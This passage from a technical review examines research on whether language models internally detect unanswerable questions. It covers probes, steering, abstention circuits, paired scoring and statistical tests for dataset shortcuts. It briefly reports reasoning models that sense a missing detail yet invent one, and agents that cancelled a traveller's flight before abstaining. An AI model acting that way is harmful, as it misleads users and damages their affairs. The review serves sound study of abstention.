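In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions paired with passages. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and those in MuSiQue require facts from several passages. For each dataset, they trained a probe on 800 questions. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions with the smallest model, Flan-T5-XXL.

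| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own abstentions, ordinary prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Model's own abstentions, prompt with a hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Probe, ordinary prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Probe, prompt with a hint | 89.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 |

The hint was an instruction on what to reply if a question was unanswerable. It greatly changed the model's behaviour but barely affected the probe's scores. The activations evidently already contained the relevant information, and the hint led the model to use it.

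Probes trained on one dataset did worse on the other two, but still did much better than a baseline that used the model's first layer. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the probes largely detect something abstract instead of "dataset-specific shallow features". Their baseline is too weak to show this, because the first layer represents a single token before any information from the rest of the prompt has been added, so it can't contain cues from the question's wording either. A word-count classifier would have been a better comparison. Kamiński and colleagues later tested one on SQuAD 2.0 and their own version of MuSiQue, and it did far worse than the probes, which supports the original conclusion.

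A second weakness is that Slobodkin and colleagues made the unanswerable questions for Natural Questions and MuSiQue in nearly the same way, by pairing questions with similar passages that lacked the answer. Transfer between those two datasets is therefore less impressive than transfer to or from SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions.

### When the signal transfers but the threshold does not

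Two later studies had less clear-cut results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary, which had about 131,000 features in this study. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. If a model had a general concept of unanswerability, one of these features might capture it.

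Heindrich and colleagues looked for features of Gemma 2 that predicted whether SQuAD questions were answerable. The best one was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for an ordinary probe. They then tried both on other kinds of question:

- Sulem and colleagues' simple questions about events, such as where an arrest took place
- yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some of which use a variable that the prompt never defines
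- questions about a person's age, where the person is either a well-known actor or someone with an invented name

The probe and several features worked well on the equations, and a few features matched the probe on the event questions. The features did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on the ages, but a few features did reasonably well there. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with over 80% accuracy, but their search on SQuAD had not picked out the features that worked on the other datasets. Combining up to five features did not generally beat the best single feature on new datasets.

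The probe's transfer also varied a lot with the random sample of SQuAD questions used to train it, even though probes trained on different samples had similar weights, so any single transfer result is hard to trust. Accuracy can also exaggerate a failure to transfer, because a probe classifies a question as unanswerable when its score exceeds a threshold. If all the scores are a little higher on a new dataset, the probe may classify every question as unanswerable while still scoring the unanswerable ones higher than the answerable ones.

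Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, show that this matters a great deal. They replaced the trained probe with something simpler, the average activations for unanswerable questions minus the average for answerable ones:

**v** = mean(**h** | unanswerable) − mean(**h** | answerable)

A question's score is how far its activations lie along **v**. Lavi and colleagues computed a candidate **v** for each layer and for several token positions after the question. They then added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable".

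They tested this on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B with four datasets of questions about passages. They report that recall, the share of unanswerable questions a method catches, fell on unseen datasets by 30.2 percentage points for a trained classifier and 7.4 for the simple direction, though the individual results give 7.9 for the direction. Recall ignores false alarms, so the table also gives macro-F1, which counts errors on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The figures average the results for both models.

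| Method | Recall, same dataset | Recall, new dataset | Macro-F1, same dataset | Macro-F1, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 86.7 | 56.5 | 87.1 | 67.3 |
| Direction | 82.7 | 74.8 | 83.1 | 70.8 |
| Direction, new threshold | – | 79.8 | – | 80.5 |

By macro-F1, the classifier lost about 20 points on new datasets and the direction lost about 12, leaving their scores there less than 4 points apart. Part of the direction's advantage in recall came from flagging too many questions as unanswerable. With Llama, the direction from SQuAD 2.0 flagged 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but its macro-F1 of 48.6 implies that it also flagged about 84% of the answerable ones.

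The last row shows the results when Lavi and colleagues kept each direction but chose a new threshold using labelled questions from the new dataset. With Llama, MuSiQue's direction caught 18.5% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions at the original threshold and 78.1% at the new one, and macro-F1 rose from 51.0 to 82.5. The direction therefore transferred to SQuAD 2.0 but needed a new threshold. Lavi and colleagues did not reset the classifier's threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that a simple difference of averages transfers better than a trained classifier.

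A developer who doesn't know what users will ask can't choose the threshold this way. Kamiński and colleagues used probes to decide when a model should abstain, with thresholds set on other datasets. For two of their models, the probe flagged 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, although it usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance. Telling the model to abstain when necessary worked better.

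### Six datasets and three grounds

Lavi and colleagues' four main datasets all test whether a passage contains the answer. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether the signal is shared across three reasons a question can be unanswerable, with two datasets for each: maths problems with missing information (SUM and UMWP), passages that lack the needed information (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), and questions about things nobody knows (SelfAware and KUQ). They trained probes on six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families, and measured AUROC, which avoids the threshold problem because it depends only on how the probes rank the questions.

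| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| One maths dataset | The other maths dataset | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage dataset | The other passage dataset | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware | SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that probes can detect more than the traces of one construction method. Competition problems edited by o3-mini look quite different from UMWP's simple word problems. In Kamiński and colleagues' version of MuSiQue, every question appears once with passages that answer it and once with passages that don't, so the label can't be inferred from the question's wording. A word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.48 on this dataset, which is close to chance.

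Transfer results between maths and passage questions are much less stable. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues used the layer where probes did best on the datasets they were trained on. With four datasets, transfer scores between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding KUQ and MuSiQue changed the best layer for three models, and the range widened to 0.38 to 0.94. Between maths and MuSiQue, scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. A score of 0.17 means the probe usually ranked the answerable question as less answerable than the unanswerable one. Depending on the model and layer, the two kinds of missing information can look like one signal, unrelated signals or opposite ones.

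The SelfAware probes scored about 0.995 on SelfAware itself but failed on SUM, which looks like the clearest sign of a separate signal. By a rule Kamiński and colleagues set before the first test, four of the six models counted as having separate signals. When they chose the layer using only the training dataset, all six did.

### Probes can learn shortcuts too

The SelfAware result has another possible explanation. SelfAware's answerable questions come from quizzes, so a probe trained on it may have learned to recognise quiz questions. That would not help on SUM, where the answerable and unanswerable problems come from the same competitions. The model might still have a general signal for unanswerability that the probe did not use because recognising quiz questions was enough.

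Kamiński and colleagues tested this with lexical residualization, a way of removing whatever the words alone can predict:

1. Describe each question by its word frequencies.
2. Train a linear model to predict the activations from those frequencies.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual activations.
4. Train a new probe on what is left.

For example, if one activation is 3 and the question's words predict 2, the probe receives only the remaining 1. This keeps the probe from using the tendency of questions containing "would happen if" to produce certain activations.

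If SelfAware's probes failed on maths only because the signals were separate, this subtraction should make little difference. The table shows its effect, with scores for SelfAware and KUQ averaged over both directions of transfer and "maths" scores averaged over SUM and UMWP.

| Model | SelfAware to SUM, before | SelfAware to SUM, after | SelfAware and KUQ, after | SelfAware to maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
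| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Transfer to SUM improved in every model and became fairly good in three of them, so at least part of the original failure came from the probes' reliance on words. The last two columns compare transfer between datasets with the same ground for unanswerability and transfer to a different ground. If unknowable facts had their own signal, transfer within the same ground should be clearly higher, but only Granite has a clear gap. In three models the two scores differ by 0.02, and in both Gemma models the probes worked better on maths than on the other dataset of unknowable facts.

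This doesn't establish a single signal either. Transfer to SUM remained weak in three models. The method removes only what word frequencies predict linearly, so it leaves differences in word order and sentence structure. It may also remove legitimate clues, such as the words "in 2050". On SelfAware itself, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92.

The geometry is just as ambiguous. Kamiński and colleagues compared the angles between the directions for the three grounds. In the raw activations, the direction for unknowable facts was 5 to 16 degrees further from the other two than they were from each other. After a rescaling that corrects for the variance and covariance of the activations, this gap was not reliably positive in any model and was slightly negative in three.

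Kamiński and colleagues call the question unresolved, which seems right. Settling it would require answerable questions written in the same style as questions about unknowable facts.

Lavi and colleagues' results on questions without passages are hard to interpret for the same reason. With new thresholds, their directions reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware, but only 59 to 62 on CREPE's questions from Reddit. The training data didn't include SelfAware's style, so the directions can't have learned it as a shortcut. Still, a direction that partly tracks whether a question asks for a specific fact would do well on SelfAware and less well on CREPE, where Wagner's probes also performed poorly.

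### A signal that fails in conversation

People often reveal a problem bit by bit. In one of Kamiński and colleagues' test conversations, a user first mentions making six trays of muffins, and later adds that each tray holds 12, that a quarter of the muffins go to charity and that the rest sell for $2 each. No one can work out the total raised, $108, until the user gives the last of these facts. Their benchmark has 423 such conversations and labels each turn by whether the user has given enough information to solve the problem.

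Probes for missing information in maths problems scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested when used to detect whether a user had given enough information in a conversation. These scores came from the middle and late layers, where probes had worked best on single questions. In most conversations, the probes there classified the information as complete one or two turns too early. The first layers gave better results, around 0.8, but this came partly from surface features of the text.

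Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.93, but so did a prediction based only on how far through the conversation a turn came, because later turns are more likely to be answerable. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns with the same number, such as all the third turns, the new probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. A word-count classifier that saw only the user's messages scored 0.79.

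The probes found nothing that word counts didn't, but the models may still have an internal signal for incomplete conversations. The results also show that a signal can fail to carry over between settings even when the reason a question can't be answered is the same, since in both settings the model lacks a number it needs.

Better detection might not help much. Kamiński and colleagues used the new probes to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question. Compared with ordinary conversations, this raised the share of correct final results in two models, lowered it in one and made no clear difference in the fourth. Using the true labels instead of the probes added at most 8 percentage points. The main difficulty was how the models used the user's replies.

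### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Models that write out their reasoning show more directly what they detect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tests five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on SUM's unanswerable problems. When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing detail or repeated themselves until they reached the output limit, sometimes restating that the problem might lack information.

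The researchers interrupted these failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model abstained at least once when interrupted. They also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. The second test is less convincing because the request itself reveals that the problem has a flaw, so the model may have found the flaw only after being told to look.

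Probes gave similar evidence. Their accuracy at separating SUM's answerable and unanswerable problems rose as the reasoning went on, and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. The researchers trained these probes on SUM as well, so the probes may have picked up traces of the editing, or responded to doubts the model had already written down. Still, the results of a practical test suggest that the probes detected something useful. In that test, whenever a probe flagged a problem as unanswerable, the system inserted an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if the reasoning depended on a missing detail.

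| Model | SUM: refusal rate | SUM: correct on answerable | UMWP: refusal rate | UMWP: correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% | 31% → 55% | 78% → 77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% | 48% → 77% | 90% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% | 82% → 93% | 94% → 92% |

The models refused many more unanswerable problems and solved almost as many answerable ones as before. Since they received no training in between, they must already have been able to distinguish the two fairly well. On SUM, a trigger based on the model's interim answers generally raised refusals less than the probe did, so the activations seem to contain information that the answers don't fully express.

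Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate what a model detects from what it outputs. They used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 versions with information removed or contradictions added. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. In seven models, the two probes' directions overlapped but were clearly different.

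Xiros and colleagues then told the models that the problem was very likely unsolvable. On unsolvable problems, only the second probe's verdict changed in 27% to 55% of cases, while only the first probe's changed in 8% to 13%. Slobodkin and colleagues' hint had a similar effect, changing what the model said much more than what a probe could detect. But the first probe is only a proxy for what a model "knows". Its labels came from the dataset, so it too could have learned signs of how the problems were altered.

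### Reading a signal and using it

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations might reveal whether a question contains the letter "q" even if this doesn't affect the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations that encode it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

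Slobodkin and colleagues did this by erasing the signal from one model, Flan-UL2. They changed its last-layer activations as little as possible while making it impossible for any linear probe to tell SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones. The F1 score for the model's abstentions dropped from 50.1 to 31.2, while its F1 on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8. The model seemed to rely on the signal when deciding whether to abstain.

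Lavi and colleagues steered the models by adding their direction to the activations, or subtracting it, at different strengths. At the strongest positive setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. At the strongest negative setting, the figures were 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction clearly affects abstention, but at full positive strength it makes the models refuse almost regardless of whether a question has an answer (the two rates at that setting give an AUROC of 0.51).

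This is partly because Lavi and colleagues selected the candidate direction that most encouraged the reply "unanswerable". Their prompt also told the models to abstain when necessary. The difference between the two kinds of question may therefore include a signal that the model is about to abstain, as well as its evidence for doing so.

A direction chosen for how well it predicts solvability may not affect behaviour. Xiros and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B along their directions. The probes' readings moved as expected, but the models abstained no more often at any steering strength. Steering did make Qwen3-4B abstain more often, but at high strength it abstained on up to 60% to 80% of solvable problems. Steering only when the first probe detected an unsolvable problem kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the false refusals.

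Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer an explanation of why models answer despite such signals. They compared how strongly a model favoured its best opening word for an answer, such as "The", with its best opening word for an abstention. If *z* is the model's score for a word, the margin is

Δ = *z*(best answering word) − *z*(best abstaining word),

and the model usually answers when Δ is positive. In ten models, tested on KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

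Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to typically about 5% of each model's parts. The parts that promote abstaining tend to act in later layers than those that promote answering, and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening them lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised false refusals from 32% to 42%, a trade-off similar to the one with steering.

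A small classifier that read these parts separately raised accuracy from 69% to 81% and cut false refusals from 32% to 13%, compared with the model's own decision. It also beat the model's own decision on SelfAware, but the classifier's training data included KUQ, a similar dataset.

### What abstention training might change

These experiments add to the evidence from SUM and the payphone problem that training may have more effect on when a model abstains than on whether it can detect that a question is unanswerable. Prompts and small interventions greatly increase abstention without giving the model any new information about the questions.

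Training could raise refusal rates in two ways. It might strengthen the link between the internal signal and abstention, so that the model refuses more unanswerable questions but few others. Or it might make the model more likely to abstain in general, as steering along Lavi and colleagues' direction does. Only the false refusal rate distinguishes the two. None of these studies compares a model's activations before and after abstention training, so they can't show which change occurs. They also don't rule out that training ties abstention to traces of the editing instead of the existing signal.

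If training mainly makes a model act on the problems it already detects, then how well it detects them limits what training can achieve. Probes detect missing information in maths questions with an AUROC of 0.9 or more, so training could improve the model's responses to those questions a lot. For false premises in real Reddit questions, probes have reached only about 0.7. Unless the models contain information that simple probes miss, training them to challenge such premises more often would also produce many needless corrections.

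## How can misleading cues be detected?

Developers can look for misleading cues in a dataset or in the behaviour of a model trained on it. Testing the dataset shows whether a shortcut is available. If "several" appears mostly in unanswerable questions, a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees the word, or it might learn to check for missing quantities instead. Testing the trained model shows whether it relies on a cue, but only for cues that somebody thought to try. It makes sense to start with the dataset, because the cues found there are most worth trying on the model.

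### Testing one word at a time

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) start from the strict assumption that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it could be negated or sarcastic. They count any correlation between a single word and a label as a flaw in the data.

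Some words will lean one way by chance, so they use a standard significance test. Suppose a word occurs in *n* questions, a share *p* of which are unanswerable, while the share in the whole dataset is *p*<sub>0</sub>. Then

*z* = (*p* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are unanswerable, and a word appears in 400 questions, 260 of them unanswerable. Then *p* is 0.65 and the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so *z* = 0.15/0.025 = 6. For a word unrelated to the label, the chance of a value this high is about one in a billion. If the word appeared in only 20 questions, 13 of them unanswerable, *p* would still be 0.65 but *z* would be 1.3, which is unremarkable.

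Testing thousands of words produces false alarms. SNLI, an inference dataset based on photo captions, contains about 28,000 different words, so a 1% significance level would flag about 280 of them by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing the 1% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to a *z* of about 5. In a balanced dataset, a word must then occur at least 25 times to be flagged, even if every occurrence is in an unanswerable question. A word that occurs in 10,000 questions is flagged if just 52.5% of them are unanswerable. Finding no flagged words in a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no misleading cues.

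Earlier studies ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, which favours rare but highly predictive words. The *z*-test also detects common words that are only weakly associated with a label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest scores for neutral hypotheses, probably because the paid workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose.

Models seem to pick up these slight correlations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input. Words with high *z*-scores raised the probability of the matching label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-scoring words. The researchers acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

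Collecting more questions in the same way doesn't weaken the cue. Suppose a writer throws away a fraction *r* of the answerable questions that contain a certain word but keeps all the unanswerable ones. In an otherwise balanced dataset, 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining questions with that word are unanswerable. If *r* is 0.46, this share is 65%, as in the example above. Four times as many questions would raise *z* from 6 to 12, but the share would stay at 65%.

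For unanswerable questions, the assumption behind the test is often too strict. "In 2050" predicts that a question has no answer partly because nobody knows the future. "Several" sometimes replaces the number needed to answer the question. A high *z*-score shows that a word predicts the label, but a person still has to judge whether it does so for a good reason.

With minimal pairs, the test should count only pairs in which the word appears in just one version. Suppose an editor adds "some" to 60 problems while making them unanswerable, and the word also occurs in both versions of another 170. Of the 400 texts containing the word, 230 are unanswerable, so *z* is only 3. But the 170 pairs contribute equally to both labels, so they carry no information about the edits. Counting only the other 60 pairs gives *p* = 1 and *z* = 7.7.

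### What a question-only classifier adds

Many cues are too weak to find one at a time. Suppose each of 100 words appears in 30% of the unanswerable questions and 25% of the answerable ones, in a dataset with 1,000 of each. Every word has a *z* of about 2.1, far below the threshold. But if the words occur independently, counting how many of them a question contains would separate the two kinds with an AUROC of about 0.79.

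A classifier that sees only the questions can combine cues in this way. Depending on its design, it can also use length, word order and punctuation. Its score, like that of a hypothesis-only baseline, describes the dataset and doesn't show what another model has learned.

A stronger classifier finds more cues, but its score is harder to interpret. If a classifier based on word counts scores highly on edited maths problems, it is probably detecting traces of the editing. A large pretrained model might get the same score by detecting that a number is missing, which is the skill the developer wants to teach. Word counts are therefore a better test for maths problems, even though they miss subtler cues.

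### Why a score below chance is not reassuring

The word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.24 on SUM's pairs, and Kamiński and colleagues write that the pairs "defeat it outright". But if the classifier had often seen the other version of a test problem in training, we can't tell from this score whether the edits left a cue.

Kamiński and colleagues used stratified five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts with the same balance of labels, trained a classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They say they kept related items together when splitting their conversations, but don't say whether they did so for SUM's pairs. If the pairs were split at random, then for about 80% of the test problems, the training data included the other problem in the pair, with the opposite label.

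Brain-imaging researchers have run into a similar trap. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, describe an imaginary experiment with two conditions, A and B, that have no effect at all. The signal is 10 in the first trial of every run and 20 in the second, and the experimenter balances the order:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (signal 10) | A | A | B | B |
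| Second trial (signal 20) | B | B | A | A |

Both conditions have an average signal of 15, so a classifier should be 50% accurate, but its accuracy is 0% when it trains on three runs and is tested on the fourth. If run 1 is left out, the training signals are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so the classifier learns that a high signal means A. In run 1 the high signal belongs to B, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, because removing one run from a balanced design leaves the rest unbalanced in the opposite direction. Separating the two versions of a maths problem unbalances its wording in the same way.

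Such a score could hide a real cue. If the split alone would push the AUROC down to 0.1, a score of 0.24 would mean the classifier had found a real cue. The score of 0.48 on MuSiQue's pairs is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could reflect no cue or a real cue offset by the split.

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on artificial data that contain no effect. For SUM, a researcher could randomly label one version in each pair "unanswerable" and keep the same folds. This would remove any link between the edits and the labels but preserve the effect of splitting pairs. If the classifier still scored about 0.24, there would be no evidence of a cue. Kamiński and colleagues checked their probes by shuffling all the labels freely, but that would not work here because the two versions in a pair would no longer always have opposite labels.

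The trap also exaggerates the probes' advantage over word counts. Kamiński and colleagues report that probes beat the word-count classifier by 44 to 72 points of AUROC on the maths and passage datasets. The 72 presumably comes from SUM, which would put the probe at about 0.96, an excellent score but only 46 points better than guessing.

Keeping both versions of a problem in the same fold avoids this error. Words that appear in both versions then cancel out in training, so the classifier can succeed only by finding traces that many edits share.

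It also helps to train a classifier on four of SUM's five types of edit and test it on the fifth. A high score would suggest that all the edits share a cue, such as o3-mini's writing style, while a score near chance would suggest that any cues are specific to each type.

Researchers can test an abstention-trained model in the same way, by checking whether a model that never saw an impossible condition in training still refuses the problem about a machine that makes 30 cans every 0 minutes. A failure would be hard to interpret, because noticing an impossible condition takes a different check from noticing a missing number. The edits by Tong and colleagues are better suited to this test, since they all remove something the solution needs. Some delete a number, some make a relationship vague, and some replace part of a condition with something plausible but unrelated. In one seating puzzle with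 a vague relationship, people are only "sitting with" each other, and a model still named a definite person in the middle. A model that had learned to check for missing information should do fairly well on whichever type of edit was left out of its training.

### Scoring questions in pairs

A model can refuse more unanswerable questions because it refuses more questions of every kind. Paired scoring avoids rewarding this by giving credit only if the model answers the answerable version of a question correctly and abstains on the unanswerable version.

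*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test AI agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In each pair, one version is a sound request and the other has a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data that should make the agent stop. An agent must get both versions right to score on a pair, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. One that refuses at random with probability *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

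These tasks differ from plain questions because an agent can do damage before it abstains. For example, some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before finding that there was no suitable replacement. But the scoring rule works equally well for questions.

A paired score measures how often a model gets both versions of a problem right, which separate averages can't show. If a model solves 80% of the answerable versions and refuses 80% of the unanswerable ones, it could be getting both right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs. A low paired score may mean only that the problems are hard, so Liu and colleagues also report how often a model correctly abstains on the unanswerable version when it has completed the answerable one.

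However, paired scoring does not detect shortcuts. In the invented example about "several", the cue appears in 90% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of the answerable ones. Suppose the questions form pairs, the cue appears independently in the two versions, and the model can solve every answerable question. If the model refused whenever it saw the cue, its paired score would be 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. On natural questions, where the word appears in 10% of both kinds, the same model would score 9%. A high paired score rules out indiscriminate refusal, but the model may still be telling the versions apart by traces of the editing.

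### Adding the cue and restoring the premise

To find out whether a model relies on a cue, a researcher can vary the cue and the missing information separately. Tong and colleagues' problem about Olivia's maths contest is a good example, because the edited version leaves out the point values and also uses more elaborate language. Two further versions would separate these changes:

| Version | Point values | Wording | Right response |
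|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Given | Plain | 7 |
| Edited | Missing | Elaborate | Abstain |
| Cue added | Given | Elaborate | 7 |
| Cue removed | Missing | Plain | Abstain |

A model that checks for the point values would get all four right. A model that refuses elaborate wording would get the original and edited versions right and the other two wrong. This would test whether Tong and colleagues' training data can teach a model to react to style.

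The most informative test compares refusal rates on answerable questions with and without the cue. If adding elaborate wording raised false refusals from 5% to 25%, the model would clearly be reacting to the wording, though it would still answer most of the questions. If the rate stayed at 5%, the test would show that the model doesn't rely on that wording, but it could still rely on other cues.

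Adding a cue must not change the right response, but adding "n't" in Sen and Saffari's test did. The edited text should also read naturally, because otherwise the model may be reacting to odd language rather than to the cue.

It's important to run the same test on the model before its abstention training. When Xu and Gao made this kind of comparison with their altered agent logs, the trained models lost far more accuracy than the untrained ones, so the training must have caused most of the reliance on the cue.

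Another test restores the missing premise in different words. A researcher could add a sentence to the end of Olivia's edited problem: "A right answer was worth five points, and a wrong one cost two." The answer is 7 again, but the elaborate wording remains. A model that had learned to look for missing information should now solve the problem. If it still refuses a restored problem that the untrained model can solve, it may be reacting to traces of the edit. As a control, the researcher could instead add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, perhaps about the prize. A model that then started answering would probably be reacting to the extra text.

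### Questions written to mislead

A test set can also consist of questions whose wording points to the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, built one for a different task, predicting whether a request to an AI system requires outside information, processing such as a calculation, or an action that changes something in the world. One example mentions 44 USB-C cables listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need to look up live stock levels, but the answer is already in the question.

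GPT-5 wrote the candidates. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended labels and checked that each was natural and unambiguous and contained a misleading cue. Choo and colleagues kept the 220 that passed and finalized the set before testing anything on it. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right. Guessing would do so 12.5% of the time.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
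|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probe of Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The probe's lead over word counts grew from about 11 percentage points on ordinary requests to 22 on misleading ones, which suggests that the probe had learned more than the vocabulary. But its accuracy fell by a third on the misleading requests. The probe may rely partly on misleading words, or those requests may be harder. Choo and colleagues did not pair each misleading request with a plainly worded version, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

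The same approach would work for unanswerable questions. "The council's plan says the bridge will open in 2050. According to the plan, when will it open?" sounds like a question about the unknown future but has an answer. A model trained on datasets like SelfAware, where answerable questions rarely mention the future, might refuse it. A useful test set would also include unanswerable questions that sound answerable, such as a precisely worded maths problem that leaves out a necessary number.

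### Subtracting what the question gives away

Tests of a model's internal state need their own check for shortcuts. Seo and colleagues want to know how much of a classifier's success at predicting a model's errors comes from information about the model, and how much from the question. Their Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, is the score a classifier can reach from the question alone. They estimate the model's share by subtraction:

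model-side part ≈ score using the model's internal state − AQE.

To estimate the AQE for Llama 3 8B, they use a different model, sBERT, to turn each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether Llama will answer correctly. sBERT contains no information about Llama. It also has just 22.7 million parameters, so they assume that it has little factual knowledge and captures only simple properties such as a question's topic and type.

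Across six datasets, the question alone predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83. Seo and colleagues then removed some shortcuts by leaving out certain types of question, such as those with only two possible answers, or by testing on topics not in the training data.

| Dataset | Internal state | Question alone (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
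| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, fewer question types | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Mintaka | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types and new topics | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

(The paper gives differences of 0.12 for HotpotQA and 0.09 for Mintaka in their original form, but these seem to subtract figures for another dataset, HaluEval.)

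On ParaRel, a classifier could reach most of the 0.89 score without looking inside Llama. Seo and colleagues also conclude that classifiers rely more on model-side information once the shortcuts are removed. The results on ParaRel and HotpotQA fit that conclusion, but the difference hardly changed on Mintaka and fell by more than half on Explain, where the answers are long.

A much simpler signal did slightly better on new topics than the classifier that used the whole internal state. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used its confidence in the first token, which had an AUROC of 0.73 on ParaRel's new topics. They suggest that a confidence score has too little room to encode a question's topic, so a classifier can't use the topic as a shortcut.

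The subtraction assumes that the contributions of the question and the model-side information add up, but they may overlap. Suppose the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.83, the model-side information alone would give 0.85, and the two together give 0.89. Subtracting 0.83 from 0.89 leaves only 0.06, even though the model-side information is very useful by itself. This could easily happen if Llama is bad at history and its internal signals also indicate uncertainty on history questions. A high AQE also leaves less room for improvement, which may partly explain why the difference grew on ParaRel once the topic no longer helped.

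The method can also overestimate self-knowledge if sBERT misses something in the question that a larger model would detect. In SelfAware, for example, the labels are the same for every model, so no part of a score can come from self-knowledge. Kamiński and colleagues' probes still scored about 0.995 on it, compared with 0.94 for word counts. Subtracting the two scores would attribute the 0.055 difference to self-knowledge, when the probes had only detected more cues in the questions. sBERT might have narrowed that gap, but the difference is best treated as a rough estimate of self-knowledge.

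*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares probes with four text baselines. The first uses word counts, and the second uses features such as length and any year mentioned. The third adds the question's subject, and the fourth adds how hard the question's author expected it to be. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline by more than the variation between folds.

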